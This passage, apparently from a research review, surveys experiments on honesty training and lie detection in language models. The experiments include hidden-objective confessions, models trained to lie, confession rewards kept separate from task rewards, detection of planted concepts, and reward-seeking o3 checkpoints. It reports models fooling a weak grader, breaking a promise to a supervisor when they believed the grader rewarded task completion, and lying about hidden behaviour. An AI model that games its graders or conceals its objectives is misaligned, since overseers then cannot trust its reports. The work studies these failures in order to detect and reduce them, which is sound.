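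The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, which gives an F1 score of 0. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.98, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none before. It still pursued its hidden objectives about as successfully after fine-tuning as before.

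In a further experiment, Li and colleagues separated the model's beliefs from the answer key. They chose very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 was wrong in all ten attempts and gave the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They trained one model to call that answer false, in line with the key, and another to call it true, as GPT-4.1 apparently believed. Training on the key mostly eliminated the spread of honesty to hidden objectives, while training on the model's beliefs restored much of it.

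This result matters for every method that takes its labels from an answer key. When the model is confidently wrong, training on the key teaches it to contradict its own belief and predict the grader instead. Similarly, in Probe-SD, models learned better from labels that followed their hidden states than from more accurate labels. Agreement with the key may therefore be the wrong target if the aim is honesty on questions that have no key.

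The spread of honesty also depended on having dishonesty to correct. When the model was trained only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied as context, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives. GPT-4.1 could already judge such answers with 99% accuracy, so it had little to learn from these examples. Training it to give wrong answers, without the admissions, reduced that accuracy to 72%. Training on both the wrong answers and the admissions therefore seems to have created some dishonesty and then corrected it.

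There are reasons to be cautious about the high F1 score. The hidden objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat text it could see. A fine-tuned copy could also detect hidden objectives almost as well in transcripts produced by the original GPT-4.1, so private access to its own states was not essential. Confessing also meant disobeying the instruction to keep the secret, and the training made the model less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

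Another experiment found that training on true factual judgements did not make models more honest on other subjects. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training models to guess whether a man or a woman wrote a text, with true final answers in some versions and false ones in others. The researchers then tested the models on 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese state censors. Training changed the models' answers by the same amount whether the final answers in training had been true or false, so the change cannot have come from learning to be honest.

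### Models that researchers trained to lie

Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025) tested honesty training on a wider range of behaviour. It covered 32 models with different forms of dishonesty, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. In three of the five test settings, researchers had explicitly trained the models to lie. They then trained the models to be honest about unrelated matters and checked whether the models still lied about the original ones.

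General honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%, according to a summary titled *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Training on honest self-reports alone raised it to 52%. When asked separately whether their earlier statements were false, the models could often recognize their own lies, distinguishing them from honest statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

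These may not all have been lies. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a survey of seven families of models trained to behave dishonestly, most of which showed only limited evidence of holding the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If training replaced a belief, later "honesty" training might just restore the old answer.

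To get clearer cases, the researchers trained 13 models that mention their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it when asked. One of the behaviours is dodging requests that could increase animal suffering, such as requests for meat recipes. The contradiction between reasoning and reply is much better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone.

Training a model to detect lies does not always help much. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, fine-tuned lie detectors sometimes barely beat models that were only given instructions, and larger models given instructions often did better.

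### Rewarding confessions separately

When one reward covers both an answer and the model's account of that answer, the model can get a higher reward by hiding a fault. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this incentive. After the model finishes a task, it is asked to report how well it followed its instructions. Another language model scores this confession for accuracy. The score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating does not lower that reward.

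Joglekar and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5-Thinking during ordinary reinforcement learning, then tested the model in situations that differed from the training tasks, including some that invited it to make up facts or cheat. Before training, the model already confessed to most kinds of misbehaviour fairly often, and training improved this modestly. The tests used a different prompt to judge whether each confession mentioned the specific fault, so the model had not simply learned the preferences of the judge used in training.

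In one experiment, a model had to write lines with a set number of words, and a weak grader checked the result. At first, the grader caught about half of the responses with wrong word counts, but this share fell as the model learned to fool it. Yet the share of responses with wrong counts for which the model confessed rose to 100%. A single reward for both the response and the confession would have given the model an incentive not to confess.

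The improvement elsewhere may have little to do with honesty. The researchers examined inaccurate confessions from the trained model and found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions. They later checked the untrained model and found no deliberate omissions there either. If the untrained model was not concealing anything, training probably made its confessions more thorough.

A judge still has to grade the confessions, and a model that admits only what the judge could discover would earn the same reward as one that admits everything. Separating the rewards therefore removes the incentive to protect the answer but doesn't solve the problem Christiano and colleagues described. Anthropic's researchers tried something similar, using a specially marked part of the response in which they always trained the model to be honest. None of their versions did better than training the assistant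 to be honest in the ordinary way and then asking it to use the marked format.

### Reports on planted thoughts

To report honestly, a model also needs access to what it is asked about. Li and colleagues' model could read its objective in the prompt, but a model's reasons for an answer may exist only in its hidden states. Conversation alone can't show whether the model has access to those reasons, because a plausible invented explanation looks the same as a true one.

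*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gets around this by creating an internal state whose content is known. The researchers added the vector for a particular concept to the model's hidden states, then asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought and what the thought was about. They could check the report against the concept they had chosen, without relying on anyone's judgement about the model's mind.

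Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected these additions in about 20% of trials, and less capable models did much worse, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. No one had trained the models to do this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant, which suggests that the ability comes mostly from post-training.

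The lack of false alarms is good evidence that some of the models' reports depend on internal states. But the models missed about four in five planted concepts, and noticing an artificial disturbance may be easier or harder than identifying the real cause of an answer. The experiments also give the models no reason to hide what they detect, so they don't test whether a model would report its internal states when it had a reason not to.

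### Behaviour that follows the grader

If a model is predicting how its grader will respond, changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used this idea to compare four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The run included no safety training.

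Some checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders. In one example from the companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a late checkpoint returned 4 when the user asked for a random odd number and stray text beside the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

Such cases are hard to interpret because a model may treat any mention of a grader in its prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos. In one set of documents, an automated grader rewards a certain behaviour while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and compared their behaviour. The opposing preferences matter because a model taught only the grader's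 preference might assume that everyone else shares it.

The first tests covered coding habits that have no right answer, such as using single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When two of those other parties disagreed, the results changed comparatively little over training.

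The researchers then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
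| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A test under that condition alone would make the late checkpoint look more trustworthy, although its honesty depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

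The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a single training run. Safety training might also have changed the result. The documents affected behaviour too, since both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the checkpoint had before fine-tuning, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better, but concluded that this could not adequately explain the trend.

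The method did pick out models with a known tendency to please graders. Another group had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, that version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The corresponding figures for Kimi K2.5 were 15 and 2.

None of these experiments trained a model to abstain or to state calibrated confidence and then examined its honesty about its own actions, reasoning or goals, so they don't show whether such training improves that honesty. Researchers could test this directly with Li and colleagues' tasks by giving a model hidden objectives before and after RLCR or Probe-SD and comparing how often it admits to them.

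The invented documents could also test whether a calibrated model fits its stated confidence to what graders reward or to what users want. One copy of the model would learn from them that graders reward high confidence while users want accurate confidence, and another would learn the reverse. If stated confidence on the same questions rose in the first copy and fell in the second, the model would be adjusting its reports to the grader, and good calibration on graded questions would be little reason to trust its confidence elsewhere.
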